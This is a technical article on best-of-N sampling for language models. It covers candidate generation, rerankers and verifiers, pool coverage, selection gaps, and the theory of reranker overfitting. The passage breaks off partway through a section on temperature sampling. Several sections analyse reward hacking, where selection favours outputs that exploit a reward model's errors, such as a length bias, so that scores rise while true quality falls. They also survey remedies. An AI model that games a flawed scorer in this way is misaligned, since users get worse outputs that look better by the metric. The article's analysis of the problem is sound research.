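# Candidate generation and reranker overfitting in best-of-N sampling for language models

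## How best-of-N selection works

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes N candidate outputs for the same input, which form the candidate pool. A second model or metric, called the reranker, scores each candidate, and the system returns the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives rejection sampling and reranking as other names for the method. It is common in mathematics, programming and machine translation. According to *Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), nearly all the top systems at recent rounds of WMT, the main annual machine translation competition, used reranking to pick their output or to build their training data.

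As a formula, with x for the input, C for the candidate pool and r for the reranker:

ŷ = argmax r(x, y), over all y in C

The formula selects the candidate in the pool with the highest reranker score, r. This score only approximates true quality, meaning what the user wants from the output. The result therefore depends on how good the pool is and how closely the reranker tracks true quality, as *EEL* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) points out.

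### Generating the pool

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Sampling draws the next token at random from these probabilities, so repeated runs on the same input give different outputs. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens. Beam search, long the standard in translation, instead extends several partial outputs in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. Its candidates tend to be more alike than samples are, as *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) explains.

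In translation, the most probable output is often not the best, so selection needs a reranker to provide a score from outside the generator. The same paper cites earlier findings that quality drops when beam search uses a very wide beam, and that the single most probable translation is often an empty string.

### Kinds of reranker

A reward model is a model trained on human preferences to give an output a numerical score. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They then trained a model to give each summary a number, so that the difference between two numbers predicts the choice:

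P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If summary A scores 1 point higher than summary B of the same post, the model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the summary the person chose. Only differences between scores for the same post are meaningful, so a score of 3 can't be interpreted on its own.

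A verifier judges whether an answer is correct. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the probability that a solution is right. On a new problem, the system writes 100 solutions and returns the one the verifier ranks highest. The labels are imperfect because a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning counts as correct. A verifier can also be an ordinary program, such as unit tests for code or the proof checker Lean, or a language model prompted to act as a judge. Lean makes no mistakes on the proofs it can handle, but it can be used for few tasks. Judges and reward models can score almost any task's answers, but their scores are noisy and they accept many wrong answers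 (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025, *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*).

In machine translation, a quality-estimation (QE) metric can serve as the reranker. It scores each translation against the source sentence, without a human reference translation. Researchers train these metrics on human ratings of earlier translations.

### Selection by agreement

Two other selectors use agreement among the candidates. Majority vote returns the most common answer. For example, if five samples end in 18, 18, 24, 18 and 20, the system returns 18. This requires answers in a form that lets a computer tell whether they match. Two programs can do the same job with hardly a line in common, so *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) treats exact voting over program text as little more than a fallback.

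Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding carries the idea over to longer text by replacing exact matches with similarity. A metric u compares each candidate with the others, and the system returns the one with the highest average:

score(y) = (1/M) × Σ u(y, yⱼ), over M comparison candidates yⱼ

Take three translations A, B and C, where A and B have a similarity of 0.8, A and C of 0.7, and B and C of 0.4. The averages are 0.75 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.55 for C, so MBR selects A. The similarity metric u is usually one that researchers built to compare a translation with a human reference, and MBR uses the model's own candidates in place of that reference. This takes more computation, since a QE metric scores a pool of 128 candidates in 128 runs, while MBR needs about 16,000 comparisons. MBR also still depends on an imperfect metric, because u can have its own weaknesses. Chen and colleagues treat MBR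 as another case of the general formula, with a score that depends on the rest of the pool.

### Pool coverage and the selection gap

The case for a larger pool is simple arithmetic. Suppose 10% of a model's samples on some question are correct. The chance that 20 independent samples all fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the pool contains at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.9^20, about 88%. This probability is the pool coverage. For a success rate p and N samples,

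pool coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

At p = 0.1 it is 41% for 5 samples, 65% for 10 and over 99% for 50.

The formula applies to one question with one success rate, and it misleads when applied to an average over many questions. If a model answers half the questions correctly 20% of the time and the other half never, its average success rate is 10%, but 20 samples cover only 49% of the questions. In practice, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from 2024, solved problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average, and the formula predicts 96% coverage with 10 samples. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculated only 61% from the success rates on individual problems. Coverage was lower because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

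Coverage helps a user who receives a single answer only if the system selects a correct candidate. Iyengar writes the chance of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the system selects it if it does. In the example with 20 samples, a reranker whose scores are unrelated to correctness effectively picks at random and is right 10% of the time. This loses the whole gain from 10% to 88%, so 20 samples give the same accuracy as one. A reranker that prefers wrong answers is right less than 10% of the time.

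Researchers measure the loss from imperfect selection against oracle selection, which uses knowledge of the right answer to choose the truly best candidate in the pool. Nobody can deploy an oracle, but no reranker can do better on the same pool. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the oracle's accuracy equals the pool's coverage. The selection gap is the difference in true quality between the oracle's choice and the reranker's. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call it the generation-verification gap.

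*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) shows how much the gap can vary on one fixed set of candidates. Hou sampled 32 responses from OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, to each of 512 grade-school maths questions and ran several selectors over them. Some were perfect verifiers with a share of their verdicts flipped at random. Another only checked whether the response had the required format.

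| Selector, on the same samples | Accuracy | Selection gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle selection | 77.2% | 0 |
| Verifier, 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% | 24.1 |
| Majority vote | 45.5% | 31.7 |
| Verifier, 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% | 48.5 |
| Format check only | 21.3% | 55.9 |
| Verifier, 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% | 56.1 |
| No selection (one sample) | 20.9% | 56.3 |

A verifier that is right 90% of the time still loses almost a third of the oracle's accuracy. The reason is clearest on a hard question. If only one answer in 32 is correct, flipping 10% of the verdicts marks about three wrong answers as correct, and they tie with the right one. The format check instead fails because it measures a real property of the response that has little to do with whether the answer is correct.

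The gap does not vanish with a stronger generator. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Hu drew five programs per problem from Qwen3.6-35B. The first program passed 72.3% of the time and oracle selection reached 84.1%. Running the tests supplied with each problem got to 80.5%, a selection gap of 3.6 points, while asking a language model of the same family to choose got only to 75.8%. That language model replaced a wrong first program with a right one in 199 cases and did the reverse in 98. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, about 88% of the pools held five identical answers, and even the oracle gained just 3 points over the first sample. No reranker could have done much there. (Hu's "oracle gap" is this distance between the oracle and the first sample, a different quantity from the selection gap.)

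Majority vote can fail when the right answer is in the minority. In Iyengar's MATH data, its accuracy stays near 43% while coverage climbs to 98%. A trained verifier's advantage over majority vote depends on the task. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares the two on pools of 32 that contain both right and wrong answers, the only pools where the choice of selector can matter. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the verifier cut the error rate from 24.7% to 3.1%. On grade-school maths, the two had similar accuracy, at 76.5% and 75.4%.

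### Reranker overfitting

Besides missing good candidates, a reranker can be overfit, and this problem gets worse with more searching. Reranker overfitting means selecting outputs that the reranker mistakenly scores too high, so that its score rises while true quality stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization, and Sriraman and Block (2026) call it reward hacking in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*.

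In training, "overfitting" usually means that a model's weights fit accidents of the training examples, so the model does worse on new ones. Best-of-N selection changes neither the reranker's weights nor the generator's. The harm comes from the reranker's scoring errors, because picking the highest of N scores favours candidates whose scores are too high, and a larger pool contains more of them.

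Best-of-N selection can exploit a reward model's errors, such as a bias towards length. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries, then checked whether their reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edit also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. That error is modest for any one pair, but a pool of several hundred summaries may well contain a long, padded one that outscores a better short one.

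A selection gap alone does not prove overfitting, because a reranker can miss many of the best candidates and still return better text as N grows. Detecting overfitting requires tracking both the reranker's score and the true quality of the text it selects.

Selection and training can also respond differently to the same errors. Hou used the verifier with 10% flipped verdicts both to select candidates and as the reward for training the model. Selection kept 57% of the gain from a perfect verifier, while training kept 91% in one run and 106% in another, which amounts to no measurable loss. Hou attributes the difference to training averaging over many verdicts, while selection depends on the single top-scoring candidate. Two runs on one small model are weak evidence, and the flips were random. When the reward was the format check, whose errors are systematic, training kept only 30% and 16%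 of the gain.

Translation researchers call this metric bias. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, describe it as a form of reward hacking in which the score on the metric used to pick the translation improves out of proportion to the translation's quality. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, introduce the broader term metric interference, which also covers metrics that influence a system through its training data.

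The usual precaution is to evaluate outputs with a held-out scorer, a metric that wasn't used to select them. When Pombal and colleagues used the neural metric COMET for MBR decoding from English into Chinese, the COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while chrF, which counts matching strings of characters, fell from 43.2 to 39.8. The drop in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, since a good paraphrase also scores badly on it. But neural metrics that share training data and architecture with COMET can share its errors, so high scores from them are also weak evidence of better translations.

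### Ways to enlarge the pool

The simplest way to enlarge a pool is to draw more samples from the same model with the same settings. A developer can also change the temperature or the prompt, or add a second model. The remaining option is to build new candidates from existing ones. Recombination joins words or spans from existing candidates, often using a lattice (a graph of tokens in which every complete path is one candidate). In synthesis, a language model reads the candidates and writes a new answer. The oracle limit of the original pool caps the quality that selection alone can reach, but it doesn't cap newly built candidates, which can be better or worse than everything in that pool.

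Mathematical analysis and tests against known true quality mostly cover the effects of drawing more samples. Comparison with the best candidate in the pool shows whether varied sampling has added anything worth selecting. The evidence on recombined and synthesised text comes mainly from held-out scorers and human judgement, because such text can contain mistakes that none of its source candidates made.

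## What mathematical analysis predicts as N grows

Researchers treat the language model as a source of random outputs and the reranker's score as true quality plus an error. They can then calculate how good the chosen output will be for any N, including pools far too large to generate. The result depends heavily on the kind of errors the reranker makes, as two simple mathematical models show.

### Two worked models

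In the bell-curve model, true quality and the reranker's score both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The average true quality of outputs with a given score is then half that score. The highest of 10 independent scores is 1.54 on average, so the chosen candidate has an expected true quality of 0.77. This rises to 1.25 with 100 candidates and 1.62 with 1,000. Expected quality keeps rising with N, but more slowly than the score, and each tenfold increase in N adds less than the one before.

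In the decoy model, outputs are either right or wrong. 10% are correct and score 1. Another 1% are decoys, meaning wrong outputs that fool the reranker, and these score 2. The remaining 89% are wrong and score 0. The system returns a correct output only if the pool contains at least one correct candidate and no decoys. The pool has no decoys with probability 0.99^N, and it has neither decoys nor correct candidates with probability 0.89^N, so

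chance of returning a correct output = 0.99^N − 0.89^N

This chance starts at 10% for a single sample, peaks near 73% at N = 23 and drops to about 37% at N = 100. From N = 230 on, it is lower than for a single sample. Pool coverage is above 99.9% at N = 100, so almost all failures at that size come from selection.

| N | Bell-curve model: expected score | Bell-curve model: expected true quality | Decoy model: expected score | Decoy model: chance of a correct output |
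|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 10% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 59% |
| 23 | 1.93 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 73% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.63 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.00 | under 0.01% |

This difference does not show up in the usual measures of a reranker's accuracy. The correlation between score and correctness is 0.83 in the decoy model, well above the 0.5 in the bell-curve model. When one correct and one incorrect output are drawn at random, the decoy model's reranker scores the correct one higher 98.9% of the time. The reranker is unreliable only at the top of the score range, where every output is a decoy. As N grows, the selected output is more likely to come from that range, so the errors there determine whether quality keeps rising.

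### When high scores are mostly error

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this top range in general. They write the score as true quality plus error and calculate how the average true quality of outputs scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. Best-of-N selection is slightly different, but a larger pool raises the winning score, which has a similar effect to raising the threshold.

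The effect of increasing N on true quality depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A heavy-tailed distribution has a tail that shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, so extreme values are not very rare. The tail of a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, shrinks faster. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is light enough, and quality has no upper limit, the average true quality of high-scoring outputs grows without limit. This happens in the bell-curve model, even though its error has three times the variance of true quality. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true quality falls back to that of the original model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes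 a target.

For example, an output with a score of 10 could be a mediocre one with a quality of 0 and an error of 10, or a better one with a quality of 1 and an error of 9. If errors follow a standard normal distribution, an error above 9 is about 15,000 times as common as one above 10, so high-scoring outputs are very likely to have some real quality. If errors instead have a heavy tail, where the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, an error above 9 is only 37% more common than one above 10. Since good outputs are uncommon, the typical selected output is then an ordinary one with a very large error.

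Light tails alone are not enough. The decoy model has no error larger than 2 points, but it fails because its errors depend on quality, with only wrong outputs getting inflated scores. Kwa and colleagues give a subtler example, in which true quality follows a standard normal distribution. Outputs with quality between −1 and 1 have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, and the reranker scores all other outputs perfectly. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the average quality of high-scoring outputs tends to 0, the average over all outputs, because an output with a score of 6 is far more likely to be a mediocre one with a large positive error than one whose true quality is 6.

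Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of two open reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. On 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, Starling's scores were close to a normal distribution. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the small model's scores also looked light-tailed, but it was unclear whether Starling's were. An automated search for token strings with extreme scores found none high enough to matter. These results are only partly reassuring, because the measurements cover the scores and not the errors, and 16,000 samples provide little information about outputs that occur once in a million. Gao and colleagues had earlier seen true quality fall when they optimised hard against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors depended on quality, though they accept that a stronger search might still find heavy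 tails.

### How far best-of-N moves from the original model

Developers often try to limit the damage from reranker errors by keeping the outputs close to what the original model would have written. The standard measure of closeness is Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-N, it is the average, over the outputs that selection returns, of

log (probability of the output under best-of-N / probability under the original model)

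A value of 0 means that selection changes nothing. Many papers have used log N − (N−1)/N as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is only an upper limit:

KL divergence ≤ log N − (N−1)/N

With natural logarithms, the limit is 1.40 at N = 10, 3.62 at N = 100 and 5.91 at N = 1,000. Best-of-N therefore moves away from the original model slowly, by at most about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in N once N is large.

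The formula comes from replacing each output with its percentile u in the reranker's ranking. For a single sample, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. For the best of N samples, the density is N × u^(N−1), so the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is log N + (N−1) log u. The average of log u for the best sample is −1/N, so the average log ratio is log N − (N−1)/N.

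This derivation treats every percentile as a different output, so the formula is exact only at N = 1, where both sides are 0, and in the limit where every output's probability approaches zero. It is a close approximation as long as N² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1. Long free-form text usually meets this condition, but short answers often don't. If a model has only two possible outputs, each with probability one half, the KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69. The formula gives 3.62 at N = 100 and keeps growing, even though drawing more samples has little effect once the pool is almost certain to contain the better output.

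Beirami and colleagues checked this numerically for models with between 10 and 10,000 equally likely outputs, and found that the divergence levelled off when N reached roughly the number of outputs. They also ran Gemma 9B on a few hand-picked prompts. For prompts whose answers varied little, such as a question about the capital of France, the formula was already well above a tighter bound at N of about 20. Earlier studies that relied on the formula therefore overstated how far best-of-N had moved from the base model.

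The same paper shows that the selected output beats a fresh sample from the original model at most N/(N+1) of the time. The N candidates and the fresh sample are each equally likely to be the best, so the best is one of the candidates with probability N/(N+1). This win rate is based on the reranker's own scores, so true quality can fall even with a 99% win rate at N = 99.

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee good text either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence close to zero and no gain in true quality. A simpler and more useful limit here is that best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely as it is in a single sample, because the reranker can only choose outputs that appear in the pool. Rare outputs with inflated scores can come close to this limit. In the decoy model, decoys make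 up 1% of single samples but 21% of the outputs returned at N = 23, where the maximum is 23%.

### Best-of-N judged by expected quality

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* how close any selection method can get to a good target when the reranker is imperfect. They fix one prompt and treat true quality as a number between 0 and a known maximum, set to 1 here for simplicity. Their results depend on two quantities.

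The reranker's error, ε², is the average squared difference between its score and true quality over outputs from the original model. This average can be small even if the reranker makes serious errors on rare outputs. For example, a reranker that is wrong by one point on one output in 10,000, and perfect on all others, has an ε of just 0.01.

The coverage coefficient, C, measures how well the original model covers good responses. It is different from pool coverage, since it doesn't depend on N. It compares the original model with a target distribution of good responses:

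C = average, over responses from the target, of (probability under the target / probability under the original model)

Suppose the target distribution is the original model's distribution conditioned on the answer being correct, and the model is correct 10% of the time. Each correct answer is then ten times as likely under the target as under the original model, so C = 10. If the model is correct 1% of the time, C = 100.

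The loss is the target's expected true quality minus that of the selected response. Huang and colleagues prove that every selection method faces some problem on which it loses at least a quarter of √(C × ε²). With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.025. For best-of-N, they prove that the loss is at most a constant times

C × log(1/ε) / N + √(N × ε²)

The left-hand term is the risk that the pool contains nothing good enough, and it shrinks as N grows. The right-hand term is the damage from the reranker's errors, which grows because best-of-N can make rare errors N times as common. Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which the loss grows in proportion to √N × ε, apart from logarithmic factors. These problems show that large pools can do harm, which an upper limit alone doesn't prove.

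Even with the best N, which balances the two terms, best-of-N can only guarantee a loss proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the limit for any method is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, these are 0.01 and 0.001. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of N removes this difference in the worst case, because increasing N to find better candidates also weakens the protection against errors.

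Best-of-N has a stronger guarantee when no response is far more likely under the target than under the original model. With a well-chosen N, its loss is then proportional to ε, apart from a logarithmic factor. On tasks with right and wrong answers, where the target is a correct answer, this condition is no stricter than the requirement on C, so well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal. In open-ended writing, a few excellent responses may be far more likely under the target than under the original model, in which case the weaker guarantee applies.

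To avoid the conflict, Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It uses N only as the computing budget and adds a separate setting, β, to control caution:

1. Draw N responses from the original model and score them.
2. Find a cutoff λ such that the scores exceed λ by β on average, counting scores below λ as an excess of zero.
3. Go through a set of N responses one at a time. The theory requires fresh draws, but the experiments reuse the same ones. Reject any response that scores λ or less, and accept any other with probability (score − λ) / (maximum score − λ).
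4. Return the first response accepted. If none is accepted, return one extra sample.

If a pool has scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and β is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.5, because the excesses over it are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. The algorithm aims to return the response with a score of 0.8 three times as often as the one with 0.6, and never the other two. With β = 0.5, the cutoff drops to 0, and each response's chance of being returned is proportional to its score. With β = 0.05 or less, only the top response remains, as in best-of-N.

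The algorithm approximates the output distribution that maximizes expected score minus a penalty of β times the chi-squared divergence from the original model. This divergence rises steeply when a rare output becomes much more likely, so no response can become more than about 1/β times as likely as under the original model, however large the pool is. With the right β, the loss is within a constant factor of the limit for any method.

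Developers have to tune β because the right value depends on C and ε, which they don't know. The algorithm also needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε^(2/3) for best-of-N. If quality starts above the guaranteed level, it can still decline as N grows, but not below that level.

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on mathematics and science questions, using small models from 2023 and 2024 and up to 20,000 responses per question. The results below show the change in accuracy, in per cent, relative to a single sample for Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

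| Reward model | Best-of-N, N = 8,192 | Pessimistic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The pessimistic algorithm clearly prevented harm from the weakest reward model. It made no clear difference with the two strongest, and many differences on other tasks were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the pessimistic algorithm, because the researchers used its best β but ran best-of-N at one very large N. Sriraman and Block interpret the same experiments as showing that when N was also well chosen, best-of-N mostly did better in accuracy or in the number of samples needed. Huang and colleagues suggest that their tasks were too lenient a test of best-of-N, since all of them had right and wrong answers.

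### The hacking threshold and soft selection

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define the point where further optimisation starts to do harm. Their definition applies to any selection method with a setting θ, such as N in best-of-N, that raises both the expected reranker score and the KL divergence as it increases. Reward hacking occurs if there is a value θ† such that every larger setting gives lower expected true quality than θ† does, even though the expected score keeps rising. They call the setting where expected true quality peaks the hacking threshold. It is N = 23 in the decoy model, and the bell-curve model doesn't have one.

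In their main theorem, they claim that expected true quality changes direction at most once as N grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They title the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", although it allows quality to rise throughout.

The theorem is also too broad as stated, because it covers any bounded measure of true quality. Suppose one output in 10,000 in the decoy model is correct and scores 3, higher than the decoys. The chance of returning a correct output still rises to about 73% and then falls to about 5% near N = 460, but it climbs again and passes 99% by N = 50,000, so the curve has two turning points. A single peak does follow if average true quality rises with the score up to some level and falls beyond it. This narrower condition is plausible for many rerankers, but developers would have to check it before relying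 on the theorem.

Choosing a smaller N is one way to stay below the threshold. Another is soft best-of-n, a method from earlier work by some of the same researchers. It draws n candidates and then picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores:

probability of returning candidate i = e^(λ × scoreᵢ) / sum of e^(λ × score) over the pool

With λ = 0, soft best-of-N is equally likely to choose any candidate. As λ grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-N. For the pool with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, setting λ to 5 gives the candidates chances of 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%. Unlike the pessimistic algorithm, soft best-of-N never rules out a low-scoring candidate.

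Khalaf and colleagues choose λ or N with a procedure called HedgeTune. It needs a set of outputs that have both reranker scores and measurements of true quality. The procedure first converts each reranker score into a percentile u. It then calculates how expected true quality changes as the setting increases, and searches for the value where the change is zero. For best-of-N, with q(u) as the average true quality of outputs at percentile u, it solves

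∫ q(u) × (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1) du = 0

and rounds N to a whole number. For soft best-of-n, the condition is that the covariance between true quality and percentile is zero among the outputs returned. At that λ, a higher score has stopped being a sign of higher quality, so favouring high scores more strongly brings no benefit.

The need for true-quality measurements is a serious limitation, which Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest a one-time calibration using a language model as judge or a reward model that needs too much compute for everyday use. Both also make errors, so the procedure may tune towards a second imperfect score.

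They ran two kinds of experiment. In the synthetic one, they generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and defined true quality as equal to the reranker's score, except among the highest-scoring responses, where quality fell as the score rose. When this decline affected only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ improved expected true quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-N for N of about 50 or more. Because the researchers built the fault into the data, the result confirms little more than that the method works under its own assumptions.

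The other experiment used errors that arose from training. The researchers used AlpacaRM, an established reward model, as the measure of true quality and trained small Pythia rerankers on its preferences, in some cases with 25% of the labels wrong. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When quality rose and then fell as N grew, a tuned N gave the peak quality, and soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the same peak without declining at larger N. When the reranker disagreed with AlpacaRM throughout, the best λ was 0, which means ignoring the reranker.

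Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which sets the number of candidates to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. It closely approximates the distribution with the highest expected score for a given KL divergence, and it has one setting to tune. It still returns the top-scoring candidate, so it has a hacking threshold like best-of-N.

### Best-of-N judged by win rate

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable view of best-of-N by changing how they measure success. They use the win rate, the chance that the selected output has higher true quality than a fresh sample from the original model, with ties counted as half. They also measure the reranker's error differently, as the share of pairs of outputs from the original model that it puts in the wrong order. A pair that is tied in either true quality or the reranker's scores, but not both, counts as half an error.

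They argue that this fits practice better, since reward models usually learn from pairwise choices and only the order of the scores may be meaningful. Doubling every score would leave each choice unchanged but could greatly increase the squared error that Huang and colleagues use.

With e for this pairwise error, they prove that best-of-N loses at most a constant times

N × e × log(1/e) + (the part of the target out of reach)

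A target response is out of reach to the extent that matching the target requires making that response more than about N times as likely as it is under the original model. The term that measures this shrinks as N grows. The term with e is again the reranker's errors multiplied by N.

Sriraman and Block also prove a lower limit of nearly the same size for every method that works only from samples and their scores. Best-of-N with the right N is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best such method, and it needs close to the minimum number of samples. The wrong N is still harmful. In the decoy model, the reranker misorders 1.1% of pairs by this measure, but 1.1% times 100 is more than 100%, so the guarantee gives no information at N = 100.

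Their remedy is much simpler than the pessimistic algorithm. The system draws N candidates, keeps the highest-scoring N/M of them, rounded up, and returns one of these at random. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, for example, it picks at random from the top 100. When N is no larger than M, this is ordinary best-of-N. The loss is at most a constant times

M × e + (the part of the target out of reach) + 1/N

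Here M replaces N as the factor that multiplies the reranker's errors, and it also determines how much of the target the variant cannot reach. With M fixed, a larger N only makes the bound smaller, and Sriraman and Block prove that the variant removes reward hacking in this sense. Developers still have to choose M well, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the dominant method where developers don't need this property. Their paper is theoretical and has no experiments.

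They also show that, on some problems, the pessimistic algorithm loses more win rate than their variant by an arbitrarily large factor. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, who proved the pessimistic algorithm optimal for expected quality rather than win rate.

The disagreement depends mostly on how much rare, excellent outputs should count. Suppose that nearly all of a model's outputs are worth 1 point, a few are worth 2, and one in a million is worth 100. A system that always returns a 2-point output and one that always returns the 100-point output would both win almost every comparison with the original model, although the second has 50 times the expected quality of the first. Huang and colleagues show best-of-N failing on problems they construct, in which rare outputs have a large effect on expected quality but barely affect the win rate. The win rate seems a reasonable measure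 for chat replies, where users mostly want a response that is better than usual, but it is less suitable when one outstanding result is worth far more than many good ones.

The choice of error measure also matters, because a reranker can do well on one and badly on the other. It can order every pair correctly and still have a large squared error if its scores are on the wrong scale. It can also have a small squared error and misorder many pairs if most outputs are almost equally good. When answers are either right or wrong, expected quality and win rate are equivalent, and both papers find tuned best-of-N close to optimal. Both also find that a large enough N can cause harm. Neither gives a usable value of N, since their results describe worst cases and leave the constants unspecified.

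### The remedies compared on the worked models

The table shows how often each rule returns a correct output in the decoy model. The settings are the best possible for this model, and a developer could find them only by knowing true quality.

| Selection rule | Pool size | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 23 | 73% |
| Best-of-N | unlimited | 0% |
| Soft best-of-n on percentiles, λ = 24 | unlimited | 72% |
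| Pessimistic algorithm, β = 0.12 | unlimited | 83% |
| Random choice from the top ninth (M = 9) | unlimited | 90% |

Choosing at random from the top ninth of outputs works well because most of them are correct, and the decoys among them are no longer picked ahead of the correct ones. This ranking of selection rules doesn't hold in general, because the decoy model used here happens to favor random choice.

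In the bell-curve model, the same caution reduces quality. A random choice from the top ninth gives an expected true quality of about 0.85 however large the pool becomes, while ordinary best-of-N reaches 1.62 at N = 1,000 and is still rising. A developer can't determine which of the two situations applies from the reranker's scores alone.

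## Experiments on how the candidates are produced

The mathematical results treat every candidate as an independent draw from a fixed generator. In practice, developers choose how to draw the candidates, which affects both the contents of the pool and how easily the reranker makes mistakes. Many of the experiments below measure the pool by oracle selection, which separates the generator's contribution from the reranker's.

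### Beam search and near-duplicates

Beam search of width 2 keeps two partial outputs at a time:

1. Keep the two most probable first tokens.
2. Extend each of them with every possible next token and calculate the probability of each result.
3. Keep the two most probable results, even if both grew from the same partial output.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the outputs are complete.

The third step tends to produce near-duplicates. Suppose an answer starts with "Paris" with probability 0.7 and "Lyon" with probability 0.3, and each can continue in four equally likely ways. Each "Paris" continuation has a probability of 0.175, and each "Lyon" continuation has 0.075. The beam holds both cities after one step, but after the second it holds two answers that start with "Paris".

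Salnikov, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs*, needed many different answers to each factual question, so they used an existing alternative, diverse beam search, which splits the beam into groups. The groups choose their tokens in turn, and each later group ranks its options by

log probability + λ × (dissimilarity from the earlier groups' choices)

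In a simple version, the dissimilarity is −1 if an earlier group has just chosen the same token and 0 otherwise. With λ = 1 and two groups of one output each, the first group chooses "Paris". For the second group, "Paris" scores log 0.7 − 1 = −1.36 and "Lyon" scores log 0.3 = −1.20, so the second group chooses "Lyon". The groups don't compete for places afterwards, so "Lyon" stays in the pool. This version compares tokens, not meanings, so a later group can avoid the penalty by rewording the same answer.

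Salnikov and colleagues tested the method on Mintaka, a set of complex factual questions, using fine-tuned T5, Mistral and Mixtral models from 2024 or earlier. The top answer was often wrong, but the correct answer was often among the first 10 to 40 candidates.

Near-duplicates make the effective N smaller than the nominal N. Suppose a pool of 20 candidates contains five phrasings each of four independent answers, and each answer has a 10% chance of being correct. The pool coverage is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%, compared with 88% for 20 independent answers. The same happens with continuous scores. If three quarters of the variance in normally distributed scores comes from text that all the candidates share, such as a common opening, the best of 100 candidates is expected to exceed the average score by only as much as the best of about six independent ones, though the reranker still has to score all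 100.

Independent samples can also repeat each other, as in the GPQA-Diamond pools where all five answers were usually the same. The coverage formula still holds when this happens. The repetition means that the model rarely gives any other answer to the question, so more samples are unlikely to help.

### Temperature, nucleus and epsilon sampling

In sampling, the candidates don't compete for places, so a probable answer can't push out a less probable one. The temperature T replaces each token's probability p with

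p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

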